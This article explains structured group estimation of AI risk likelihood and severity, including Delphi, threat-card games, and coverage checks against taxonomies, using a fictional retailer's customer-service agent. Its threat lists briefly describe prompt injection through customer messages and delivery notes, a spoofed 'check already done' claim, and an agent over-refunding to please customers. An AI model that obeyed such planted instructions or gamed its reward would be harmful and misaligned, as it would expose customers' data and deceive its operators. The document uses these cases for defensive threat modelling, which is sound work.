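# Structured group estimates of the likelihood and severity of AI risks

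## What a group is asked when it estimates a risk

Structured group estimation is a way to judge risks when there are too few records to calculate them. People who know a system or subject list the ways it could cause harm, then estimate numerically how probable each one is and how bad it would be. They follow a set procedure so that an outsider can later see what question each person answered and how the answers were combined. Such a procedure is generally called elicitation, which Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity", often in the form of probabilities. In work on AI, the group may be a software team in a planning meeting or several hundred specialists answering an anonymous survey about catastrophes.

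### Why ask people, and why a group

Motor insurers can price accidents from a long record of past accidents, but AI has no comparable record. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note a "paucity of data" on harms directly attributable to AI systems. The 22 experts at a workshop that informed *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) worried that developers publicise good examples and keep quiet about failures, and that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did. Incident records also often lack detail on the AI tools involved. AI systems change fast, so a failure rate from last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

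Judgement has these problems too. Jackson and colleagues concede that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, recommends elicitation only when the best available research doesn't provide enough knowledge for a timely decision. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, go further and ask whether safety analysts have any justification for being more confident in an estimate because it comes from experts or combines several opinions.

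There are two usual reasons to ask several people to estimate a risk. First, no single person knows enough. The developer who wrote a refund function knows what it permits, and the supervisor of the support desk knows what customers will say to get a refund. Second, averaging can cancel errors. If the true probability of a mishap is 10% and two people guess 4% and 14%, their average of 9% is closer than either guess, because one guessed too low and the other too high. Averaging helps only to the extent that the errors are independent. If both people took their figure from the same alarming news story, averaging does not remove the error they share.

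Most of the methods in use descend from Delphi, in which people estimate anonymously, see the group's answers and estimate again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it around 1950 (accounts differ on the date), and an early application was a Cold War project for the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave its aim as the most reliable consensus obtainable from a group of experts. Early critics included Sackman (1974), whose *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND itself, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The software engineer Barry Boehm produced a variant, Wideband Delphi, in which participants talk between rounds. Software teams turned that into Planning Poker, a card game for estimating how much work a feature will take, and *Protection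 Poker* (Williams, Gegick and Meneely, 2008) adapted the game to security risk. For AI, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) returned to the anonymous survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds.

### A customer-service agent and its six-person team

In this fictional example, an online retailer is about to release an AI agent for customer service. The agent is a language model connected to the retailer's software. It chats with customers, reads their records, and issues refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval. The retailer has 400,000 customers and expects a million conversations a year. Six people must judge the risks before launch: the product manager, the developer who built the record look-up, the developer who built the refund function, a tester, the supervisor of the support desk, and a privacy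 lawyer.

Their situation is common. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports on a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders. Nearly two-thirds already had AI customer service agents running, and 74% had shut one down or rolled it back, most often because of worry about exposed customer data (31%). Sinch, which sells communications products, commissioned the survey, so the percentages deserve some caution.

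### Threat, likelihood, severity and expected loss

A **threat** is a specific way in which a system could cause harm, through attack, misuse, error or its own behaviour. For the retailer's agent, an attack might be a message with hidden instructions that make the agent send out other people's records. Misuse might be a customer repeatedly claiming that a parcel never arrived. An error might be confusing two customers with the same name and reading out the wrong address. A threat from the agent's own behaviour might be giving refunds nobody is owed because its training rewarded it for satisfied customers.

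Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the danger causes damage. In their example, crossing the ocean in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it in a liner is a small one, though the hazard is the same. Jackson and colleagues apply this distinction to AI and treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk. A test score showing that an AI model can write attack software therefore doesn't establish how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

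**Likelihood** is the probability that a defined event happens to a defined unit (a product, a company, the world) in a defined period. For something that will happen once or never, such as a leak in this agent's first year, Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of confidence. They set the scale with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. When the support supervisor puts a leak at 10%, she should be as confident that it will happen as she would be of drawing one of the first hundred coupons.

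**Severity** is the size of the harm if the event happens, in natural units such as dollars or deaths, or on a defined scale. Multiplying likelihood by the loss in money gives the **expected loss**. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance in a year that the agent shows one customer's record to another, and that this would cost $200,000 in compensation and legal work:

0.10 × $200,000 = $20,000 a year

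When an event can happen many times a year, the calculation has to include its frequency. Murray and colleagues multiply how often someone starts a chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the resulting harm. If the retailer receives 500 false refund claims a year, and one in ten succeeds at a cost of $120, its expected loss from them is $6,000 a year.

Expected loss is useful for setting a budget, but it doesn't distinguish a loss the company can absorb from a rarer one that could ruin it. Suppose the team also considers the theft of the whole customer database, with a probability of 0.1% a year and a cost of $20 million. The expected loss is again $20,000. The retailer could pay for the single wrong record out of a year's profits, but the theft might put it out of business. Kaplan and Garrick therefore reject the common formula that risk is probability times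 consequence and prefer "probability and consequence". They keep the full list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage, and use it to draw a curve showing the chance of losing at least a given amount. With only these two threats, the retailer has roughly a 10.1% chance of losing $200,000 or more in a year, and a 0.1% chance of losing $20 million or more. Murray and colleagues want AI risk models to produce claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", each of which is one point on such a curve.

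### Why "how likely is a data leak?" has no answer

If the product manager asks the other five only how likely a data leak is, the differences between their numbers will mean very little, because each person has to fill in what the question leaves out.

People estimating the risk of a leak may not agree on what counts as one. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a case in which a Meta employee acted on flawed advice from an AI agent, which let unauthorised engineers inside the company reach sensitive user data for over two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest internal rating, "Sev 1", but also told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". A privacy lawyer might well call that a leak, while a developer who thinks of leaks as data leaving the company would not. The lawyer could therefore estimate the risk at 30% and the developer at 3%, even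 if they have the same view of the agent.

The choice of unit and period can change the number even more. A participant might believe that the agent has a 10% chance of at least one leak in a year. If the yearly chance stays constant and the years are independent, the chance over five years is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If the year's risk is spread over a million equally risky, independent conversations, the chance is about one in ten million per conversation. And if 200 retailers used the same agent under the same conditions, each with an independent 10% chance, a leak at one or more of them within the year would be almost certain. People who hear "one in ten million" will make different decisions from those who hear "almost certain", though both figures express the same belief.

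The group's estimate also depends on which safeguards it assumes. The agent might open a record only after the customer types in a one-time code, or it might accept a name and a postcode. Saeri and colleagues had experts estimate each risk twice for the same five years, once with existing practices continuing and once with governments and organisations making "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The mean probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, so the assumed safeguards reduced it by nearly half. The researchers kept the description of those efforts short to avoid anchoring the experts on numbers. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, which could explain some of the difference between the two estimates.

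The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gives a usable standard for such questions. It calls a question well-defined if, at least in principle, someone could determine the answer in a way that would make the assessors sure to agree on it. The practical test is to name a study or procedure that would settle the matter. The guidance also advises checking the draft question word by word, since "high" is ambiguous and "safe" and "negligible" imply a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

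The retailer's team could get there in a few steps. "How likely is a data leak?" becomes "How likely is it that the agent gives a customer's personal data to someone with no right to see them?", which fixes most of the event. They still have to decide whether colleagues count, and they decide to treat exposure inside the company as a separate threat. Adding the unit, the period and the safeguards gives:

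> If this retailer's agent can open a record only after the customer enters a one-time code, what is the probability that, in the first twelve months after launch, the agent at least once discloses a customer's name together with their address, orders or payment details to someone outside the company who has no right to that information?

An auditor with the complete conversation logs and the identities of the people in the chats could answer the question yes or no at the end of the year. Team members may still disagree widely about the probability, but they are now disagreeing about the agent.

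Specialists can also misunderstand the questions. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covered the chemicals decaBDE and HBCD, the experts said afterwards that individual interpretations or misunderstandings of the questionnaires might have affected the answers, and they considered this critical. They also wanted an "I don't know" option, because the form offered only "very low confidence", which they considered different.

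### Four tasks that workshops run together

A risk workshop often combines at least four tasks in one long conversation. One person names a danger, another says it would never happen, and a third says it would be terrible if it did.

| Task | Question for the retailer's team | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Listing threats | In what ways could this agent cause harm? | A list of specific threats |
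| Checking coverage | What share of the relevant threats does the list contain? | Gaps found, and some idea of how many remain |
| Judging likelihood | How probable is this event, for this agent, in this year, with these safeguards? | A probability or a range |
| Judging severity | If it happens, how large is the harm? | Dollars, people affected, or a level on a defined scale |

Three of the rows match the questions with which Kaplan and Garrick open a risk analysis: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents from 1975, raised the problem of coverage. They said they were less worried by the scenarios in the study than by the ones its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios, with its own probability.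 Analysts then at least have to state how much they think they have missed, even though they can't identify the missing scenarios. The problem is worse for general-purpose AI because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, such systems can fail in new ways that are hard to list beforehand.

Keeping the tasks apart helps prevent a group from dismissing threats too early. When the tester suggests that a customer could talk the agent into refunding an order twice, and the developer replies that the code forbids it, the group may drop the threat before anyone has estimated it or checked the code. The developer's objection is a judgement of likelihood, so it belongs in a later round, with his reasons. Separating the tasks is also useful because the best-informed person changes from one to the next. The support supervisor may know most about how often customers lie, while the lawyer has a better idea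 of what a disclosure would cost.

The tasks still depend on one another, partly because the wording of an event affects how well a group can estimate its severity. "At least once discloses a customer's details" covers the disclosure of one record as well as 400,000, so no single severity estimate makes sense for it. Kaplan and Garrick made the same point about reactors, where "pipe break" is a category that covers breaks of many sizes, each with somewhat different damage. They advise choosing categories that do not overlap. The retailer's team could split its question by the number of customers affected over the year, with one category for fewer than 100 and another for 100 or more, and estimate likelihood and severity for each. Both estimates also depend on the list of threats, because the team makes neither for a threat that isn't on it.

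## Drawing up a list of threats with cards

The retailer's team could start its list by brainstorming threats at a whiteboard, but some software teams start from a deck of threat cards. Each card gives a category of attack, a question or a one-line story, and the group decides whether it applies to their system. One card in the game Elevation of Privilege reads "The system has no logs". A team that draws it has to work out what its own product records, and may find that nobody knows. The cards in Protection Poker carry numbers, which teams use to score threats they have already listed.

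### A round of Elevation of Privilege

Adam Shostack designed the card game Elevation of Privilege at Microsoft around 2010. He had first tried a software tool to get ordinary developers looking for threats, but it was "tedious", he said in *Let's Play! Raising the Stakes for Threat Modeling With Card Games* (Fiscutean, 2022). The game's six suits are the categories of STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme for sorting attacks: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have).

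Before dealing, the group draws a diagram of the system. The retailer's diagram would show the customer, the agent, the customer database and the refund function, with arrows for the data that pass between them. Three to six people then play a trick-taking game like whist. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Elevation of Privilege* (2009), whoever holds the 3 of Tampering leads, and the others follow clockwise, in the same suit if they can. Each player reads their card aloud, explains how the threat could arise in this system, and records it. If a player can't connect the card to the system, play moves on. The highest card of the suit led takes the trick, unless someone has played an Elevation of Privilege card, which is a trump. Players earn one point for each threat and one for each trick they take.

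An invented first trick for the retailer's team might go like this:

| Player | Card | Threat the player describes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record look-up developer | 3 of Tampering: home-made encryption or integrity checks | None, because the retailer uses standard ones | 0 |
| Refund developer | 9 of Tampering: attacker controls state information | The agent rereads the chat to see whether a customer has entered the one-time code, so a customer could write that the check is already done | 1 |
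| Tester | 5 of Tampering: attacker replays old data | A customer resends a refund request and gets the money twice | 1 |
| Support supervisor | King of Elevation of Privilege: attacker injects a command that runs with higher privileges | A customer's message contains instructions, and the agent obeys them as if the retailer had written them | 2 |
| Privacy lawyer | 6 of Tampering: attacker writes to a data store the system relies on | A customer hides instructions in the delivery notes, which the agent reads later | 1 |
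| Product manager | 8 of Tampering: no integrity protection for data on the network | None | 0 |

The supervisor has no Tampering card, so she may play a trump. She takes the trick and leads the next one.

In the game, the tester's double refund goes on the list even though the developer dismissed it earlier. Under the rules in *Elevation of Privilege (EoP)*, an online guide to the game, a card is valid even if a player knows of a control that already deals with the threat, because the group can then discuss the control.

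Another rule is less helpful for estimating risk. Players settle arguments about a threat by asking, "Would we take an actionable bug, feature request or design change for that?" Microsoft acknowledges in its instructions that a threat can fail this test and still be real; the question keeps people focused on things they can fix. But suppose the refund developer believes that no software change would reliably stop the model from obeying hidden instructions. The group could then leave out one of its most serious threats because it has no fix. A team that wants a risk estimate should write such threats down too.

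The aces have no threat printed on them, so a player holding one has to think of a threat that isn't on another card. Shostack (2014), in *Elevation of Privilege*, suggests that groups might be generous about what counts as new, especially with people who aren't security experts. Optional rules give other players a point for each further threat they add to someone's card. Microsoft's *Elevation of Privilege* web page lists, among its reasons for ending a game, a player feeling that the cards are slowing them down in coming up with valid threats.

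### Categories, open prompts and questions

OWASP Cornucopia also uses category cards. Colin Watson created it at the end of 2012 to help web application developers identify security requirements, following the secure coding practices of OWASP, a software security foundation. Five of its six suits cover areas such as authentication and cryptography, and the sixth contains threats that didn't fit in the others. The cards give the attackers names. On the 6 of Session Management, for example, "Gary" takes over a user's session because it stays open too long.

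Cards this specific can also teach players about attacks they don't know. Watson worried that some attacks would be unfamiliar, but found that having to ask about them got people involved. The rules also require everyone to contribute in each round. Fiscutean reports that this is meant to include people from cultures that discourage criticising others' ideas. At the end of a round, the players vote for the best card. In the game Fiscutean watched, Shostack won a vote by arguing how bad it would be if an attacker could guess session identifiers. Voting this way mixes a judgement of severity into the listing, so a team that uses Cornucopia should keep the threats that lose the vote.

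The Security Cards are much more open, and are meant to encourage "broad and creative thinking". Denning, Friedman and Kohno (2013), in *The Security Cards*, divide the 42 cards into four suits, one for each of four questions: which human assets an attack could affect, who might attack and why, what resources they might have, and how they might do it. The Expertise card in the University of Washington's *Adversary's Resources* (2013) suit includes a "proficient con artist" among its examples. For a customer-service agent, that may be more useful than a card about encryption, since the agent's job is to talk with people. The World View card, from the University of Washington's *Adversary's Motivations* (2013) suit, covers people who might attack a company for ideological reasons. Neither card specifies which part of the software to examine, so the players have to work that out themselves.

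LINDDUN GO is a deck of 35 question cards about privacy. The name is an acronym for seven kinds of privacy threat, which include linking data about a person, identifying them, and collecting or sharing too much. Wuyts, Sion and Joosen (2020), in *LINDDUN GO*, developed it as a lighter version of a method that required considerable privacy expertise. Each card names the "hotspots", the places in a system where the threat can start, and gives questions for deciding whether it applies, with examples and consequences. A player draws a card and the whole group answers the questions for every hotspot. When nobody can find another threat, the next player draws, and the session continues until the deck runs out. Wuyts and Barbera (2021), in *No Threat No Sweat*, advertise "low effort", although Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*,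 put a typical session at several hours.

The choice of deck affects what a team counts as a threat. In Elevation of Privilege, a customer who can deny having requested a refund is a threat, and detailed logs are the remedy. LINDDUN lists the opposite threat, evidence that ties a person to an action they might have good reason to deny. Its inventors think this matters only for a few systems, such as those for whistle-blowers. Still, a retailer that plays only Elevation of Privilege will probably decide to keep every conversation, and may never consider how that affects its customers' privacy.

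Some cards, such as Charles Weir's, present a story with its likelihood already filled in, so they cover estimation as well as listing threats.

### Decks for machine learning

A deck contains the threats its makers thought were common when they made it. The original Elevation of Privilege had no 2 of Tampering because its designers couldn't find another tampering threat common enough to include. In 2022 Shostack filled the gap with a card about an attack on the system that builds the software. Decks made before language models became widespread have a larger gap, and at least two newer decks try to fill it.

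Isabel Barberá adapted LINDDUN GO to create PLOT4AI, keeping the question format but widening the subject from privacy to AI systems generally. The first edition, from 2022, had 86 threats in eight categories, including security, safety, accessibility, and ethics and human rights. A typical card has a question about a choice the team has made, such as what data to train on, and an explanation of which answer signals a risk.

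Elevation of MLsec keeps the rules of Elevation of Privilege but replaces the threats. Elias Brattli Sørensen created it at Kantega, a Norwegian software company. He drew on OWASP's lists of top risks and on two risk analyses from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, one from 2020 on machine learning in general and one from 2024 on large language models. The 2020 analysis divides a system into nine components and adds a tenth category for the system as a whole. Kantega grouped these into four suits, for dataset, input, model and output risks, to fit a 52-card pack. Dataset risks are trumps. Kantega's *How can we secure AI systems with gamification?* warns that the deck is not comprehensive, since its makers chose risks that suited a game.

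Some cards would be more useful to the retailer's team than others. The input cards apply directly to hidden instructions in a customer's message. But if the retailer rents its model from another company, nobody at the table can say much about the training data, which is the subject of the trump cards. The team could record what it doesn't know as a finding and ask the supplier.

The only evidence so far that the deck works is opinion. Kantega tried it with 40 visiting university students and thought it showed promise as a learning tool. Sydseter, in *Gamification for threat modeling of machine learning*, recommends it after using it on his own company's AI features. Neither account compares the threats players found using the cards with those found without them.

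### How well do the cards work?

Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, of Oxford and the University of the West of England, have studied cards for AI more carefully. In *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, they made 11 cards about how predictive machine-learning tools go wrong in health and social care, for instance by disrupting workflows or creating extra work. Each card has a definition, an example and questions. The researchers tried the cards with 26 practitioners at two English organisations, an adult social services department and a group of primary care practices.

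Participants liked having the problems laid out for them. One contrasted the cards with workshops that start from "a blank piece of paper". Technical staff said the cards made them think about social workers and patients as well as data quality. Ten of the 11 people interviewed had used the example on the back of the card. Several liked examples from fields close to their own because these got them thinking beyond their own project.

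The second half of the workshop went less well. Participants planned a response to each problem by picking from a list of ready-made countermeasures. Most participants at the social services department felt that the list kept them from considering new ideas, and one said it "stifled any kind of wider creative thinking". The researchers then changed the exercise so that people sketch eight ideas of their own in eight minutes before they see the list, but haven't yet tried the new version in a workshop.

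The same people welcomed a ready-made list of problems but resented a ready-made list of solutions, which is a little odd. Perhaps they knew their own workplaces well enough to notice which solutions were missing. Missing threats are harder to notice, so a deck could narrow a group's thinking without anyone complaining.

The participants also rated each problem for likelihood and severity, on axes marked only "low" and "high". They couldn't tell whether positions in between were allowed. Some took severity to mean damage to the project, others damage to the organisation's reputation.

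All of this evidence is about what participants thought of the method. The study had no control group, and Reinmund and colleagues did not measure how many problems people would have found unaided. The lead researcher also ran the workshops and had long-standing relationships with both organisations, which the researchers say probably influenced how people took part. At the primary care site, a shortened session covered only three of the 11 cards, and only two of the 16 people there gave interviews.

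Langthaler and colleagues tested LINDDUN GO on a case where part of the answer was known. Three people with no experience of the method applied it to a plan for charging electric cars in a local energy community. One version of the plan included a deliberate weakness by sending detailed household meter readings to an outside forecasting company. The team found the weakness, along with threats it had not foreseen. But the researchers designed the plan around that weakness, so this is poor evidence that newcomers would spot it. The same cards also applied to the safer version, which kept the readings inside the community, and the team distinguished the two by its own judgement about whom to trust with the data. The team could not assess one whole category of threat, whether an outsider could detect that someone was using the system, because this required details, such as the wording of error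 messages, that a design-stage diagram doesn't contain.

The largest comparison comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a study with more than 250 participants, from beginners to professionals. Teams learned one method and applied it to a test system, either a drone or an aircraft maintenance app, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. Mead reports results for 23 teams using the Security Cards, 13 using STRIDE (applied component by component, without a card game) and 17 using Persona non Grata, in which people invent a villain, give him goals and skills, and work out what he would do.

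As a group, the teams using the Security Cards found the most types of threat, but their lists could differ a lot. Teams using Persona non Grata found a narrower range more consistently. With some methods, teams also reported many threats that weren't on the professionals' reference list, which Mead thinks may be false alarms or merely unusual. None of the three methods led teams to report most of the valid threats.

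This gives the retailer a modest reason to use open prompts, especially if more than one group can use them and pool the results. The study doesn't show that using cards is better than using none, because every team had some method to follow. A team working without a method might have done nearly as well or much worse in the same two hours.

### Why people should write before they talk

Card games make people take turns, which can cause what psychologists call production blocking. While the supervisor explains her threat, the other five have to keep their own ideas in mind, and they may forget some or decide that they no longer fit.

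*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reports the classic experiments on why people who brainstorm together produce fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people working alone. Diehl and Stroebe first tested whether group members were leaving the work to others or were afraid of being judged, and neither explained much of the gap. In their fourth experiment, they put the members of some four-person groups in separate rooms and used signal lights to control when each could speak. Groups that had to take turns, whether in one room or apart, produced roughly 40 to 55 different ideas. Groups whose members sat in separate rooms and could speak whenever they liked produced a little over 100. Letting people hear each other's ideas while they waited did not make up for the waiting.

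Those participants weren't looking for threats to software, and a count of ideas doesn't show how many were good, so the retailer shouldn't expect to double its list of serious threats. But writing alone takes only five minutes, and the mechanism should apply to any meeting where one person talks at a time.

In the nominal group technique, which Delbecq and Van de Ven developed around 1970, people first write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time, without debate, while someone records each idea where everyone can see it. Once all the ideas have been recorded, the group discusses them, mainly to clarify them and merge duplicates. Finally, people rank or rate the ideas privately. A team that plans to estimate likelihood and severity separately can skip this last step.

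Cards fit easily into the silent step. The *Threat modelling toolkit*, a set of STRIDE prompt cards, already has people write threats on sticky notes, and the examples on each card end with "And what else?" Even Elevation of Privilege allows a few minutes for thought between hands, though Microsoft's flowchart presents this as a way to improve the game's flow.

### Three cards for the customer-service agent

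Suppose the retailer's team draws one card from each kind of deck. For each card, the six people write down threats alone for five minutes, read them out in turn, and then merge the ones that overlap. This example uses real cards but invented results.

The Queen of Repudiation, from Elevation of Privilege, describes an attacker who says "I didn't do that" when nobody can prove otherwise. The Emotional Wellbeing card, from the Human Impact suit of the University of Washington's Security Cards (2013), prompts players to consider how a system might cause fear, anger, loneliness or confusion. The first Data Disclosure card in LINDDUN GO is about collecting more sensitive data than a system needs.

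| Card | Threats after merging |
|---|---|
| Queen of Repudiation | A customer has a refund sent to a new bank card, says a stranger must have done it, and gets a second refund. |
| | The agent promises a customer a refund it has no power to give, and the retailer has no transcript with which to settle the dispute. |
| Emotional Wellbeing | A violent former partner poses as a customer and gets the agent to read out her new address. |
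| | The agent confuses two accounts and tells an honest customer that the retailer suspects her of fraud. |
| Data Disclosure | To answer a question about one parcel, the agent loads the customer's full order history, including medical products, and copies it into the chat logs. |
| | The company that supplies the language model receives and keeps those order histories. |

The supervisor listed the former partner as a threat because her staff have taken calls like that. The developers had been thinking of disclosure as something that happens to a database, and none of them had listed this threat. The lawyer and the record look-up developer both listed the oversized look-up, so the team merged their notes into one entry.

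The six threats include attacks, misuse and errors, but none comes from the agent's learned behaviour, such as refunding too freely to please customers. None of the cards the team drew suggested this kind of threat, and nobody thought of it unprompted.

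## Checking whether the list is complete

The retailer's team now has six threats but doesn't know how many it has missed. Adam Shostack divides this kind of work into four questions, the last of which is "Did we do a good enough job?" (quoted in *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020). For a list of threats, the answer depends largely on **coverage**, the share of the relevant threats that the list contains.

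A long list can have poor coverage. Fifty threats might be nearly everything that could go wrong with a parking app, and a small part of what could go wrong with a hospital's records. A list can also consist almost entirely of valid threats and still leave most of them out. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, had ten teams of students look for threats in an online newspaper system. Two of the teams did very differently:

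| | Valid threats | Invalid threats | Threats missed | Share of the list that is valid | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 8 | 16 | 1 | 44 | 94% | 27% |
| Team 9 | 53 | 15 | 2 | 78% | 96% |

A reviewer would have crossed out one entry on Team 8's list and might have thought the list excellent. Precision is the share of a list's entries that are valid, and recall is the share of all valid entries that the list includes.

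A knowledgeable reviewer can work out a list's precision by reading it, but working out its coverage requires knowing which threats the list is missing. Scandariato and colleagues could measure coverage because they had an answer key. A team releasing a new product has none, so it needs a substitute.

### Why a list with gaps looks complete

The simplest check is for the group to look over its list and judge whether much is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people can do this. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes, and the one in the study was for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

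The researchers showed the full tree to 93 students. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without battery, fuel and engine. The instructions said that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. Everyone then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, including "other". Students who noticed the gaps should have moved the share of the missing branches into "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, along with those of a repeat with professional car mechanics:

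| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", while the two groups of students moved 16% and 28%. There were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased and still didn't adjust fully.

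The answers from people who saw the full tree were used as the correct answers in this experiment, and nobody checked them against garage records. The full tree may also have had gaps, and those people would have been no better able to notice them.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. Gaps in a list of threats could therefore lower a group's estimate of the total risk, as well as distort how it divides the risk between threats. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance when it was split into two, so a topic with several cards in a deck may seem riskier than a topic with one.

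Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations of the effect. People might find it hard to remember causes that the tree doesn't mention, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the tree because it looks authoritative. Memory was the main explanation, since people think of the causes on the page more easily than the ones left out.

A group working from a fixed deck is in much the same position as the students with a pruned tree. After the last card, its list includes every threat it has just read about, so the list will feel complete no matter what the deck leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, for scenarios nobody has listed, only partly solves this, because people who have just looked at a list will probably make "other" too small. The retailer's team would probably do better to list a few things that belong in "other"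 before giving it a number.

### Comparing the list with a taxonomy

A taxonomy gives the team a set of categories to check one by one. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes Microsoft's version, "STRIDE per element", as practical for people who aren't experts. The team draws its system as a diagram and classifies each part as an outside person or system, a process, a data store or a flow of data. It then considers the STRIDE categories that apply to that kind of part. With the mapping that Scandariato and colleagues give, the retailer's diagram produces 26 combinations:

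| Part of the diagram | Kind | Categories to consider | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Outside person | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 |
| Agent | Process | All six | 6 |
| Refund function | Process | All six | 6 |
| Customer database | Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 |
| Links from the agent to the customer, the database and the refund function | Three data flows | The same three for each flow | 9 |

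Four of the team's six threats fit in this grid. The former partner who poses as a customer is a case of spoofing, and the customer who blames a stranger for a refund is a case of repudiation. The promised refund with no transcript is repudiation by the agent, and the oversized look-up is information disclosure by the agent. That leaves 22 combinations blank. Some may not apply, but every denial-of-service box is empty. This suggests nobody has considered what happens if someone floods the agent with chats on the busiest shopping day of the year.

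The other two threats don't fit. The model supplier that keeps customers' order histories isn't in the grid because the team left the supplier off its diagram. The false accusation of fraud doesn't fit because it is an error by the agent, and STRIDE sorts attacks. The team could fill in all 26 boxes and still not think of an agent that gives refunds too freely to please customers. Comparing a list with a taxonomy reveals gaps only in the categories that the taxonomy's makers included.

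A broader taxonomy helps with this. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, the same taxonomy that Saeri and colleagues used for their expert panel. The domains are:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
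- misinformation
- malicious actors
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

A team can use the subdomains as a checklist by writing each of its threats beside its subdomain and looking for subdomains with no threats. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) did this for OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models, mapping the risks the policy prioritises for evaluation onto the 24 subdomains. The retailer's threats would mostly fall under privacy and malicious actors. The team would have nothing under discrimination, though the agent might well serve customers with poor English worse than others. Under AI system safety, it would have no threat from learned behaviour, where the over-generous refunds belong.

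The repository also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. All six of the retailer's threats arise after deployment. The team has missed earlier risks, such as testers copying real customer records into an insecure test system. Published frameworks have a similar slant. According to *The AI risk repository* (2024), 62% of the risks in them arise after deployment and only 13% before it.

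The frameworks reviewed in the same paper covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20, which is a good reason not to rely on any one of them. Only 7% included risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% included the welfare and rights of AI systems. The repository combines all the frameworks, so it has far fewer gaps than a typical one, but it omits any kind of harm that none of them includes.

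Ticking off subdomains is also a coarse check, because one threat fills the privacy row even if the team has missed a dozen others. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) adds that the repository doesn't show how to measure any of its risks, and isn't meant to. A team that finds an empty row still has to work out what the threat would look like in its own product and how to test for it.

### Comparing the list with what experts found

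An expert's list of specific threats allows a finer comparison. The teams in the study by Scandariato and colleagues were made up of 41 final-year master's students in computer science. The students learned STRIDE in lectures, and the teams spent an average of 25 hours each on the task. They also had Microsoft's catalogue, which arranges specific threats in 12 trees. Two of the researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the newspaper system and marked each team's report against those threats.

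On average, 81% of the threats on a team's list were valid, but the list covered only 36% of the applicable threats. Without Team 9, which had exceptionally high coverage, the average would have been 29%. The following year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that included login and access controls. Of the threats they listed, 76% were valid, and their lists covered 31% of the applicable threats.

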